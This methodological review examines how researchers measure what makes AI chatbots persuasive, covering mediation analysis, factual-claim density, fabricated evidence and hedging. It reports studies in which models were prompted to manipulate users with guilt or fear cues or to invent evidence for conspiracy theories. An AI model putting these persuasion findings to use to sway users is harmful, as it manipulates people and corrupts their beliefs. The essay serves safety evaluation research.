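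The figure of over 90% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The unexplained gap is 1.7 pp with a p-value of 0.76, which implies a margin of error of about 11 pp either way, so half of the total gap could remain unexplained. A small remainder also doesn't show that the researchers found the right mediators. A single rating of how hard the chatbot was selling might account for the whole gap without showing which feature to change. The two sets of measures also overlap. The chatbot wrote less about books it described flatly, so some of the effect of a strategy that is harder to code may be attributed to word count, which a computer measures without error.

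The result for the label is more reliable. The estimated indirect effect of adding the label and the warning was only 0.6 pp, because the chatbot used nearly the same strategies with and without them. If $a_k$ is close to zero, then $a_k\beta_k$ is too, even if $\beta_k$ is badly biased.

### Mediators that users report

Some studies use people's own reports about the conversation or themselves as the mediator. This adds the problem that the outcome may cause the mediator. For example, someone who has just changed their mind has a reason to rate the arguments as strong.

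In one 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. People then rated their partner, AI or human, on 14 statements about seven ways of encouraging donations, such as stirring emotion or explaining what a gift achieves. The AI scored higher on all 14. It probably didn't do more of everything, and the researchers note that the ratings may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". A mediation analysis using any of these ratings as the mediator would probably find a large indirect effect, whatever the AI had actually done.

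Ratings can also miss a real mechanism. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested whether people become harder to persuade after an exercise in which they play the part of a language model. The exercise improved their AI literacy but didn't significantly change their trust in AI. The estimated effect on persuasion was −0.138, just short of statistical significance, and only −0.010 of it passed through literacy. This is only weak evidence that literacy offers no protection, because the regression would hide a protective effect if people who knew more about AI were also more willing to engage with the chatbot's arguments.

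### Do more manipulative answers manipulate more?

Mediators matter to safety evaluators because counting a feature in a model's answers is much cheaper than running an experiment with people. If manipulative wording reliably predicted manipulation, evaluators could often skip the experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, measured both the wording and the manipulation with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

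Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model or read static cards. In both chat groups, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one group, its prompt told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other, the prompt didn't ask for such cues and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained at least one cue under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second, according to a language model's count. Both chat groups changed their views more than the card group, but didn't differ significantly from each other.

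If the two prompts had differed only in the cues, this would suggest that the extra cues did little. But the exclusion restriction is doubtful, because a model that fills its messages with appeals to guilt may give fewer reasons. The total effect could then be zero if two indirect effects cancelled, such as a gain of 2 pp from the cues and a loss of 2 pp from the missing reasons. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference, because each group had about 1,100 people per topic on average and only some of them counted towards each measure of belief change. The prompt that asked for manipulation did do better on some measures in the other two domains, where it strengthened more people's existing beliefs about investments and reversed more people's preferences between supplements.

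Akbulut and colleagues also correlated individual cues with outcomes. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while people who read attacks on an outside group were more likely to. The first result may mean that such appeals backfire, or equally that the model made them when users resisted, just as models make more claims to sceptics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure manipulative wording separately from its effects, and this conclusion doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

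### What better designs can buy

*Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) argues that mediation analyses of nonexperimental data are likely to be biased, and that even experiments can't remove some sources of bias. Methodologists have responded with ways to measure the bias and with designs that avoid part of it.

Sensitivity analysis is the easiest response, because it needs no new data. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, asks how large a departure from sequential ignorability would overturn the conclusion. Suppose the regression estimates the effect of each claim at 0.2 pp, and the prompt adds 15 claims. If other influences contribute $k$ pp for every extra claim, the indirect effect is 15 × (0.2 − $k$) pp. It disappears at $k$ = 0.2, which would mean that other influences add 2 pp in conversations with 10 more claims. In the example, an assertive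 tone has an effect that large, so a careful evaluator wouldn't trust the estimate.

Sensitivity analysis shows how fragile a result is, but not what the true value is. Researchers also need a method that suits the confounder they are concerned about. *Three Sensitivity-Analysis Methods to Assess Unmeasured Pretreatment Confounding Bias* covers confounders that exist before treatment, such as a user's scepticism, but not those that arise afterwards, such as a tone that the prompt creates.

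Randomizing the mediator as well does not guarantee a correct estimate of the indirect effect. An evaluator could measure in one experiment how many claims the prompt adds, and in another how much each added claim changes agreement, but the product of the two averages can have the wrong sign. Suppose that, for half of all users, the prompt adds 20 claims and each lowers agreement by 0.1 pp, because these users ask for evidence but resent being lectured. For the other half, it adds 2 claims and each raises agreement by 0.5 pp. On average, the prompt adds 11 claims and an extra claim raises agreement by 0.2 pp, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated indirect effect of +2.2 pp. The true indirect effects are −2 pp for the first half and +1 pp for the second, an average of −0.5 pp.

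The *parallel design* of Imai and colleagues randomly splits the sample in half and runs a different experiment on each half. The first randomizes only the prompt. The second randomizes both the prompt and the number of claims, for instance by editing each answer to contain a set number. In the original example, the prompt raises agreement by 3.5 pp in the first experiment, which is the total effect, and by 2 pp in the second when the number of claims is equal. The difference of 1.5 pp is the indirect effect.

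The design requires two assumptions. First, the edits that set the number of claims must not affect users in any other way. Second, an extra claim must have the same effect on each user under either prompt. Researchers can test the second assumption only on average, which isn't enough. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the differences between prompts cancel out across users, and the method finds no indirect effect although the true one is as large as possible. Without the second assumption, the design still gives a range of possible values for the indirect effect, and this range sometimes excludes zero, unlike the range from an ordinary experiment.

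Their *crossover design* gives each person both treatments in turn and, in the second round, sets the mediator to the value it took for that person in the first. Researchers can then directly observe the outcome under one treatment with the mediator value from the other, which an ordinary experiment never shows. The design assumes that the first round has no lasting effect, which might be acceptable for employers who read a series of résumés but is hard to believe for someone whom a chatbot has just tried to persuade on the same issue.

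Researchers cannot set a reader's trust or anxiety directly, as an editor can set the number of claims in an answer. For such mediators, Imai and colleagues propose *encouragement designs*, in which researchers randomly nudge the mediator up or down. For example, they could tell a random half of the readers under each prompt that the chatbot has a good record of accuracy. This design needs its own exclusion restriction, that the nudge affects agreement only through trust. The results are also informative only about people whose trust the nudge changes, who may be those without a firm opinion of chatbots.

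Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, object that measuring a mediator "breaks" the experimental design, because it brings nonrandomized data into the analysis. Researchers can avoid this by asking a more modest question. The *controlled direct effect* is the effect of the prompt when every user gets the same number of claims:

$E[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)]$

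Researchers can estimate the controlled direct effect by randomizing both the prompt and the number of claims, provided again that the edits change nothing else. This works even if claims have different effects under the two prompts, and researchers don't have to guess how many claims a user would otherwise have received. However, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect no longer isolates the indirect effect. If claims are more persuasive in an assertive tone, the difference includes part of that interaction, and the size of that part depends on the chosen $m$.

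Developers sometimes need the controlled direct effect. If a company plans to have its chatbot make exactly 10 claims in every conversation, the controlled direct effect at $m$ = 10 is how much more the facts prompt would persuade in those conversations. The company doesn't need to know how the 3.5 pp arose when the number of claims could vary.

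## Do more factual claims make a model more persuasive?

More factual claims probably do make a model more persuasive, at least in conversations that would otherwise contain few of them. But none of the main experiments varied only the number of claims, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The best evidence comes from two large studies led by Hackenburg, published in 2025 and 2026. In both, conversations with more fact-checkable claims (a higher "factual density") changed people's political views more.

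In the 2025 study, most of the 76,977 British adults who took part talked with a model that was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each of these conversations one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.34 pp further towards the model's position than a control group. The information prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, moved them 10.60 pp. Averaged across the experiments, its advantage over the basic prompt was 2.29 pp (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75).

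The prompts were assigned at random, so the information prompt caused this advantage. It also caused the model to make more claims than any other prompt did. The inference that these extra claims produced the advantage is open to doubt, because the prompt also included instructions to choose information that is new to the user, cite studies and experts, use analogies, correct misconceptions and avoid emotional appeals. Any of these could make the model more persuasive even if the number of claims stayed the same.

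Across the eight prompts, the correlation between persuasion and the number of claims was 0.77, with a wide 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 0.76 (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Neither this narrower interval nor the estimate that claims explain 44% of the variability between conditions accounts for the other ways in which the prompts differ.

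The slope also seems to depend on how many claims the answers already contain. In the first two experiments, where no prompt averaged more than about 9 claims, a straight line fitted to the eight prompts rises by about 0.4 percentage points per claim. In the third, where the information prompt averaged 22 claims, the line rises by 0.26 points per claim. The smaller slope could reflect diminishing returns, but the third experiment also used different models.

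### Is a claim always worth 0.30 pp?

If 0.30 were the effect of each extra claim, the number of claims would predict the effects of other things that the 2025 study randomized. The table shows the number of extra claims multiplied by 0.30, next to the measured effect. All the rows come from the third experiment except the one on the reward model, the program that picked the most promising of several drafts.

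| Randomized change | Extra claims | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 17.5 | +5.2 pp | +2.8 pp |
| "Norms" prompt instead of basic prompt | 7.6 | +2.3 pp | −0.9 pp |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older, information prompt | 17.0 | +5.1 pp | +5.0 pp |
| Grok-3 instead of GPT-4.5, information prompt | 13.0 | +3.9 pp | −3.7 pp |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | 1.15 | +0.3 pp | +2.3 pp |

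The number of claims correctly predicts which is more persuasive only in the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o. The norms prompt, an instruction to show that other people share the position, nearly tripled the number of claims but was slightly less persuasive than the basic prompt. Many of these claims were presumably about polls and endorsements, and they may be less persuasive than claims about what the policy would achieve.

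Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and GPT-4.5 made 22, yet GPT-4.5 was clearly more persuasive. People who talked to Grok-3 also felt they had learned a little less (75 against 79 on a 100-point scale). The reward model, by contrast, produced a large gain in persuasion with about one extra claim. It may have selected for better claims or for something unrelated to claims.

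Grok-3's result means that a developer who gets a model to make ten more claims can't count on a gain of 3 pp. It doesn't show that extra claims are useless, because the models differ in many ways.

### What the cap changed

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues reduced the amount of information more directly by capping an AI at the message length and writing speed of elite human debaters. They compared it with an uncapped AI and with coached debaters. The number of claims the debaters made and all the figures per 100 words below are approximate because they are calculated from reported averages.

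| | Uncapped AI | Capped AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before each reply | under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | 37 | 12 | 4.6 |
| Claims per 100 words | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Persuasion compared with uncapped AI | – | −4.2 pp | −4.1 pp |

The cap reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points (interval 2.8 to 5.5), which is large given that the uncapped AI moved people by about 14 points. But this reduction combines the effects of shorter messages, longer waits and fewer claims.

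The capped AI wrote about 350 words per conversation (55 × 6.4) instead of 1,900 (294 × 6.5), a fall of 82%. Its claims fell by only 68%, so claims per 100 words rose from 1.9 to 3.4. If people responded mainly to the density of facts, the capped AI should have become more persuasive, but it became less so. The loss must come from less total information, the shorter text, the delay, or some mixture of these.

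Suppose for the moment that the missing claims caused the entire loss. On a straight line, each claim would be worth 4.2/25, or 0.17 pp, a little over half the 2025 figure. If returns diminish, a logarithmic curve is more realistic:

$\frac{4.2}{\ln(37/12)} = 3.7 \text{ pp per unit of } \ln(\text{claims})$

Each doubling of the number of claims thus adds about 2.6 pp. At that rate, the information prompt in the third experiment of the 2025 study should have beaten the basic prompt by 6.0 pp, since it raised the average number of claims from 4.3 to 21.8. The measured advantage was 2.8 pp, or about 1.2 pp per doubling. The two studies used different models and issues, so they needn't agree exactly, but the comparison suggests that some of the 4.2 pp came from the shorter messages or the delay.

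### Did coaching refute the theory?

The coaching result seems at first to count against the idea that claims persuade. Forty-three debaters who had lost to the AI returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around it. They could practise against the AI, read its prompt, see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage points (interval −0.5 to 2.5), an increase that chance could explain.

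The debaters' 54% increase was small in absolute terms, from about 3 claims per conversation to 4.6. The logarithmic rule from the cap predicts a gain of 3.7 × ln(1.54), or 1.6 pp, and the smaller slope from the information prompt predicts about 0.8 pp. At a constant 0.30 pp per claim, the gain would be 0.5 pp. All three predictions are well inside the interval, and so is zero, so the coaching result can't distinguish between these theories or rule any of them out.

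It was also a before-and-after comparison, with no group of debaters who came back without coaching. Of the original 56 debaters, 13 didn't take part again, and the rest had practised more on the same issues. Comparing the debaters with the uncapped AI in each round is a partial check, because it allows for changes in the people they were trying to persuade. The gap between them narrowed by 1.9 pp, from 6.0 to 4.1, but chance could explain that too.

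The tie between the coached debaters and the capped AI is harder to reconcile with the theory. The AI made about 2.6 times as many claims, so the logarithmic rule predicts a lead of 3.6 pp, but the estimated lead was 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Even the smaller slope predicts a lead of 1.7 pp, at the upper edge of that interval. The debaters must have made up for their smaller number of claims, perhaps by choosing better ones or by responding more closely to what the other person said.

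Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive humans would be compared with AI if both made the same number of claims. Humans were 0.9 percentage points less persuasive when the data excluded the capped AI, and 1.4 points more persuasive when the data included it. Neither estimate differs clearly from zero, so claims may well account for most of the uncapped AI's lead over people. But the estimates adjust for the number of claims, a mediator that nobody randomized, and they would be biased if persuaders who make more claims also make better ones.

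The same limitation applies to their attempt to separate the effect of claims from the effect of words. When they entered both counts in one statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Counting errors make this evidence stronger, because a computer counts words perfectly but makes mistakes in counting claims, and random mistakes usually make a variable look less important. The result still doesn't rule out that a well-informed persuader both cites more facts and argues better in other ways.

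### Do the claims have to be true?

False claims might persuade as well as true ones if people can't check them during a conversation. The 2026 study gives this some support. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variance in average persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People also seemed bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

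The 2025 study suggests the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the average persuasion in each condition from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 percentage points more persuasion, compared with 0.01 for each additional inaccurate claim. The difference was about the same size in the second experiment, but there it could be due to chance.

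Grok-3 might explain the result in the third experiment. A language model used for fact-checking rated only 45% of Grok-3's claims accurate under the information prompt, compared with 72% of GPT-4.5's. If Grok-3 was less persuasive for another reason, such as its tone, this regression would attribute the difference to its false claims. The 2026 analysis of accurate claims could be biased in a similar way, so comparing conditions doesn't settle the question in either study.

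The 2025 study also included an experiment in which one model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, was told to use fabricated information. This changed persuasion by −0.73 percentage points (interval −1.74 to 0.28) compared with the ordinary information prompt. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The information prompt averaged about nine claims per conversation in that experiment, so the increase amounts to one extra false claim in every four or five conversations. Such a small change could hardly have had a visible effect, whether or not false claims persuade.

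Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, changed accuracy much more. They recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned each to an AI that argued for the theory or against it. In one experiment, standard GPT-4o had permission to invent evidence. In another, its prompt told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100:

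| | Free to invent evidence | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims per conversation | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Change in belief when arguing for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| False claims when arguing against the theory | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Change in belief when arguing against the theory | −12.9 | −11.0 |

Instructing the model to be accurate hardly changed the number of claims it made, but it cut the persuasive effect of its case for conspiracy theories by more than half. The number of claims is therefore not enough to predict persuasion. The instruction also changed other things, so this result doesn't show that the falsehoods were what persuaded people.

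In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. These conversations *lowered* belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, the effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of what it had been without the instruction. So of the 7.3 points lost overall, roughly 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the model didn't try to promote the theory. This split is only approximate, because the model may have refused mainly when a theory had little true evidence behind it, which would leave the easier cases in the remaining group.

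It is also unclear whether the arguments became weaker because they contained fewer falsehoods. When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, but the most accurate conversations may also have dealt with more plausible theories. The instruction to be accurate may have weakened the arguments in other ways, by making the model add missing context or making it less likely to draw the false conclusion.

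The researchers randomized which side the AI took, but they tested the accuracy instruction in a separate experiment with new participants, who averaged 48 years old instead of 59. The comparison could therefore also reflect differences between the samples. This is probably not the main explanation, because the case against conspiracy theories was about equally effective in both experiments.

Among the newer models tested, those that made more false claims were not more persuasive. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, Grok 4 by 20.9 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. Three models can't establish a trend, especially since they differ in many other ways. But if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, we would expect a different order.

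### Taking the evidence away

The most drastic test is to remove the facts altogether. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories with 1,297 participants across eight conditions. GPT-4 still reduced belief when it told people it wanted to change their minds, when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its messages short. It had no effect only when the prompt told it to persuade without counterevidence.

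That prompt also added stories and emotional appeals. In another condition, the AI presented facts and made no other attempt to persuade. This removed much of what else could have persuaded people, and the AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs, which makes it more likely that the missing evidence was to blame. Some factual evidence therefore seems necessary, and fairly close to sufficient, for correcting these beliefs.

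However, comparing no evidence with some evidence is of little use for estimating the effect of going from 12 claims to 37. The short-message condition is more relevant because it cut the AI's claims by about a third. Under the logarithmic rule, a cut of this size would reduce the AI's effect by about 1.5 points. With around 160 people per condition and a standard deviation of perhaps 20 points in belief change, the standard error of a comparison is about 2.2 points, so the experiment was too small to detect such a loss.

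How well the facts fit the reader may matter as much as how many there are. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. A five-turn conversation with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control participants, who either chatted about something else or read a fixed fact sheet. A fact sheet also contains many claims, but it can't address a reader's particular reason for suspecting a plot. However, the result combines the two kinds of control participants, so it doesn't show how the conversation compares with the fact sheet alone, and the two differ in more than how well they fit the reader.

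### Why might more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues name three explanations that their data can't separate, and they raise a fourth when discussing how long the effects last.

The simplest explanation for why more factual claims might make a model more persuasive is that evidence adds up. Someone who learns that parking rules raise building costs, and then that they raise rents, has two reasons to oppose the rules instead of one. Alternatively, each person may be persuaded mostly by a single argument that differs from person to person, so a model that makes many claims is more likely to include the right one. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. Finally, long messages that arrive instantly may leave people too little time to come up with objections.

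If more claims persuade people because each one adds evidence, a model that makes more true claims is informing them. If people respond only to the number of claims, the same model is persuading them through a mental shortcut, and irrelevant facts would work just as well. If more claims help because they are more likely to include the right argument, a developer could get most of the effect with a few well-chosen claims.

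We can't tell from the shape of the curve which explanation is right. Suppose each claim has a one-in-ten chance of convincing a given reader. At least one claim would then convince the reader in 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, of conversations with 12 claims, and in 98% of those with 37. Going from 37 claims to 12 would reduce persuasion by about 27%, close to the AI's 30% drop under the cap. But returns would also diminish if the evidence partly repeated itself, or if readers used a mental shortcut that made 12 arguments seem nearly as impressive as 37.

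### An experiment that could tell

A better test would keep the length of the replies fixed and change what is in them. At every turn, a model would draft six true claims that support its position. Software would then build a reply of 150 words in one of five ways, depending on a group that each user is randomly assigned to before the conversation starts:

- *One claim*: one of the six, picked at random and explained at length.
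- *Six claims*: all six, stated briefly.
- *Padded*: one random claim, plus five true but irrelevant ones, such as the year the city hall opened.
- *Announced*: one random claim explained at length, plus a sentence saying that five more findings support the position.
- *Matched*: the one claim that best answers the reasons the user gave beforehand, explained at length.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of gains over the group that gets one random claim:

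| Explanation | Six claims | Padded | Announced | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence adds up | gain | none | none | small gain |
| Better chance of the right argument | gain | none | none | nearly as much as six claims |
| Number as a sign of strength | gain | gain | gain | none |
| Too little time to object | gain | gain | none | none |

More than one explanation could be partly right, which would produce a mixed pattern. If the six claims bring no gain, the number of claims probably isn't what made the uncapped AI more persuasive, and length or speed becomes the leading explanation.

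The evaluator could find out what the cap did with two more coin flips, one choosing between replies of 100 and 300 words and the other between an instant reply and a 90-second wait. Varying the length would also address a weakness of the basic design, where fitting six claims into 150 words leaves less room to explain each one. Six claims in 300 words get as much space each as two claims in 100 words, so the evaluator could see whether claims are less persuasive when they are brief.

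To test the effect of accuracy, the software could replace some true claims with false ones of the same kind, such as the wrong year or city for a real finding. The false claims should be no more dramatic than the true ones, because otherwise a difference in persuasion could come from the claims' strength rather than their accuracy. Researchers would need to correct the false claims afterwards. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that a second conversation correcting the false claims more than reversed their effect.

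The experiment would need about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of the number in the 2025 study. If people's final views have a standard deviation of about 20 pp after adjusting for their initial views, detecting a 2 pp difference between two groups with 80% probability takes about 1,600 people in each of the five groups. Detecting whether a delay changes the gain from six claims by 2 pp would take about 3,100 people in each of the four combinations, because that estimate is a difference between two differences.

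## What effects do hedging and answering objections have?

Two answers can make the same claims but differ in how sure they sound and whether they address the reader's doubts. Hedging can change at least three outcomes, which don't always move together. These are agreement (how often users end up with the model's answer), trust (what users think of the model and whether they want to use it again), and, most important for safety, how often users accept wrong answers.

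### Hedges in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues measured all three in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For one group, the AI never hedged. For two others, the researchers picked half of the answers at random and replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge. One of these groups saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw general ones ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group got no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

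First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' own accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. They also lowered willingness to use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, though people's opinion of its competence and honesty hardly changed. With general hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, but chance could explain both differences from answers without hedges. Willingness to use the AI didn't fall with general hedges.

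Participants' explanations of the hedges suggest why the two kinds had different effects. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges. People who saw general hedges more often attributed them to conflicting sources or a hard question.

An exploratory analysis split the results by whether the AI was right. The table shows the estimated percentage of participants who answered correctly:

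| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| AI that never hedges | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 83.1 | 48.0 |

Hedging a wrong answer helped people avoid the error, but they still did worse than people who had no AI. Hedging a right answer did some harm. The hedges were placed at random, so whether they helped overall depended on how often the AI was wrong. It was wrong half the time, which is far more often than a good current model would be on most questions. General hedges lowered users' accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong, so placing them at random helps overall only if more than about 43% of answers are wrong.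 For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, random general hedges would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by about 9 points, and first-person hedges would lower it by about 2 points.

The first-person group also did better than the never-hedging group on wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). This could be chance, but people who have seen hedged answers may also check unhedged ones more carefully. If so, comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the group understates the full effect of hedging. A developer choosing how often a model should hedge needs the comparison between groups.

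The edit changed more than the stated uncertainty. An unhedged answer opened with a one-word verdict but its hedged version did not, so some people may have agreed less with the hedged version because they had to work out what the AI's answer was. Opening the hedged version with "Probably yes" would have kept the verdict.

### Putting hedges where the errors are

If a model could detect its own errors, it could hedge only its wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares this ideal with what a model can actually do.

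The researchers knew which turns of a dialogue were wrong and hedged exactly those. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the correct turns barely changed.

The study then let the model hedge according to its measured uncertainty, and 69% of the turns it hedged were wrong. Hedging lowered acceptance of these wrong turns from 57% to 41%, a drop that chance could explain. On the correct turns that the model hedged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Out of 100 hedged turns, people would therefore reject about 11 more of the 69 wrong ones and about 12 more of the 31 correct ones. If rejecting a correct answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the hedges brought no benefit, even though more than two thirds of them were on wrong answers. The figures for hedged correct turns are only descriptive, so the true balance could be better or worse.

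Whether a hedge is in the right place doesn't count as a feature in this literature, because evaluators can't determine it by applying a rule to the text alone. They also have to know which answers are correct, and they have to report the effect of hedging separately for correct and incorrect answers. An average over both applies only to models with the same error rate as the answers tested.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well wording can convey a model's confidence. The 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were too hard for most of them, so the explanation was their main clue. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations.

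In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers prompted the models for explanations at three levels of stated confidence and three lengths. Both affected people's confidence in the answer. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates came closer to that probability and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

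The experiment varied confidence and length independently, so it can separate their effects. In ordinary answers the two effects can be confused, because a model told to express its doubts may also write a longer answer, and the added length could offset part of the hedge's effect.

### When agreement stays the same

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found an effect that a survey of trust would have missed. Each of 800 people read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. Most of the explanations contained a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers randomly gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone by swapping words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". Because the study used 800 different combinations of scenario and verdict, the result doesn't depend on the quirks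 of one pair of texts.

Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone barely changed agreement with the verdict (−0.08 on a seven-point scale) or trust (0.00). But people were less likely to report an error in the reasoning. The estimate implies that if 60% would report one after a neutral tone, about 48% would after a confident one. Trust was strongly correlated with agreement (0.82), so people who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system whether or not its reasoning was sound.

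The estimate for error reports includes explanations without a planted error, where 15.5% of readers reported one anyway. A confident tone may therefore have made readers worse at spotting errors, or just less willing to report them. Reporting the effect of tone separately for explanations with and without a planted error would distinguish these two possibilities.

The way a system marks its uncertainty also affects whether people agree with it and whether they check its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared uncertainty shown for single tokens, for relations and for the whole output. The token-level cues increased agreement with the AI. The relation-level cues did not change agreement but led people to click fewer links and search the web less. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, people reported searching the internet for 34%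 of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. Readers may take a detailed display of uncertainty as a sign that somebody has already checked the answer, but take "I'm not sure" as a reason to check it themselves.

### Do words of conviction persuade?

These experiments are about judging answers. In persuasion, a chatbot might gain from sounding certain, but the evidence seems contradictory. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to persuade them to choose a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9% of the time.

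To explain the gap, the researchers counted hedges (such as "maybe"), boosters (such as "deeply"), and maximizers (words that mark the top end of a scale, such as "completely") in the chats. Claude used more maximizers than the humans did, and chats with more maximizers had higher compliance. The estimated indirect effect through maximizers was 1.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.8), about a fifth of the gap. Claude also used fewer hedges and boosters, but neither predicted compliance.

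Hackenburg and colleagues looked at the same three kinds of words in their 2026 study of AI and expert persuaders. The AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans did, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its advantage.

Both results can be true. An indirect effect is the product $ab$, where $a$ is how many more maximizers the AI used than the humans did and $b$ is the effect of each one. In the first study $a$ was positive, and in the second it was negative. If $b$ were positive and the same in both, maximizers would have helped Claude in the quiz and hurt the AI in the political conversations, where adjusting for them would have increased its lead. The sign of $a$ depends on the opponents as much as on the AI. Claude's opponents in the quiz were online workers who wrote about 14 words per question, while those in the later study included champion debaters.

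It is also doubtful that $b$ measures an effect, since nobody randomized the maximizers. One possible confounder is whether the persuader was arguing for the right answer. The quiz decided this randomly for each question, and people complied with Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% when it didn't. By chance, some people got more questions with a truthful persuader than others did. If persuaders say "absolutely" more often when they are right, those people's chats would contain more maximizers and show more compliance, even if the word had no effect. Adjusting for the number of questions with a truthful persuader would remove this bias.

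The estimate for length also casts doubt on the role of maximizers. Claude wrote five times as much as the humans, and the indirect effect through word count was 6.5 points, over four times the effect through maximizers, but the estimate was so imprecise that its interval just included zero. When the researchers analyzed five measures together, only maximizers stayed statistically significant, but significance depends on precision as well as size. Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may stand in for other features of AI writing. In their follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 used even more maximizers than Claude and was not clearly more persuasive than the humans.

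The only randomized evidence here comes from the experiment on moral judgments, where words such as "definitely" and "without doubt" didn't raise agreement. Judging by the spread of the ratings, that experiment could have missed an effect of about 3 points on a 100-point scale, so it doesn't rule out the 1.5 points found in the quiz. An evaluator could settle the question by randomly adding or removing maximizers in the same chatbot's messages, once in a quiz and once in a political conversation. The effect may well differ between the two, because a partner's certainty is evidence about the answer to a quiz question, while a question such as whether a city should drop its parking rule has no answer that anyone can look up.

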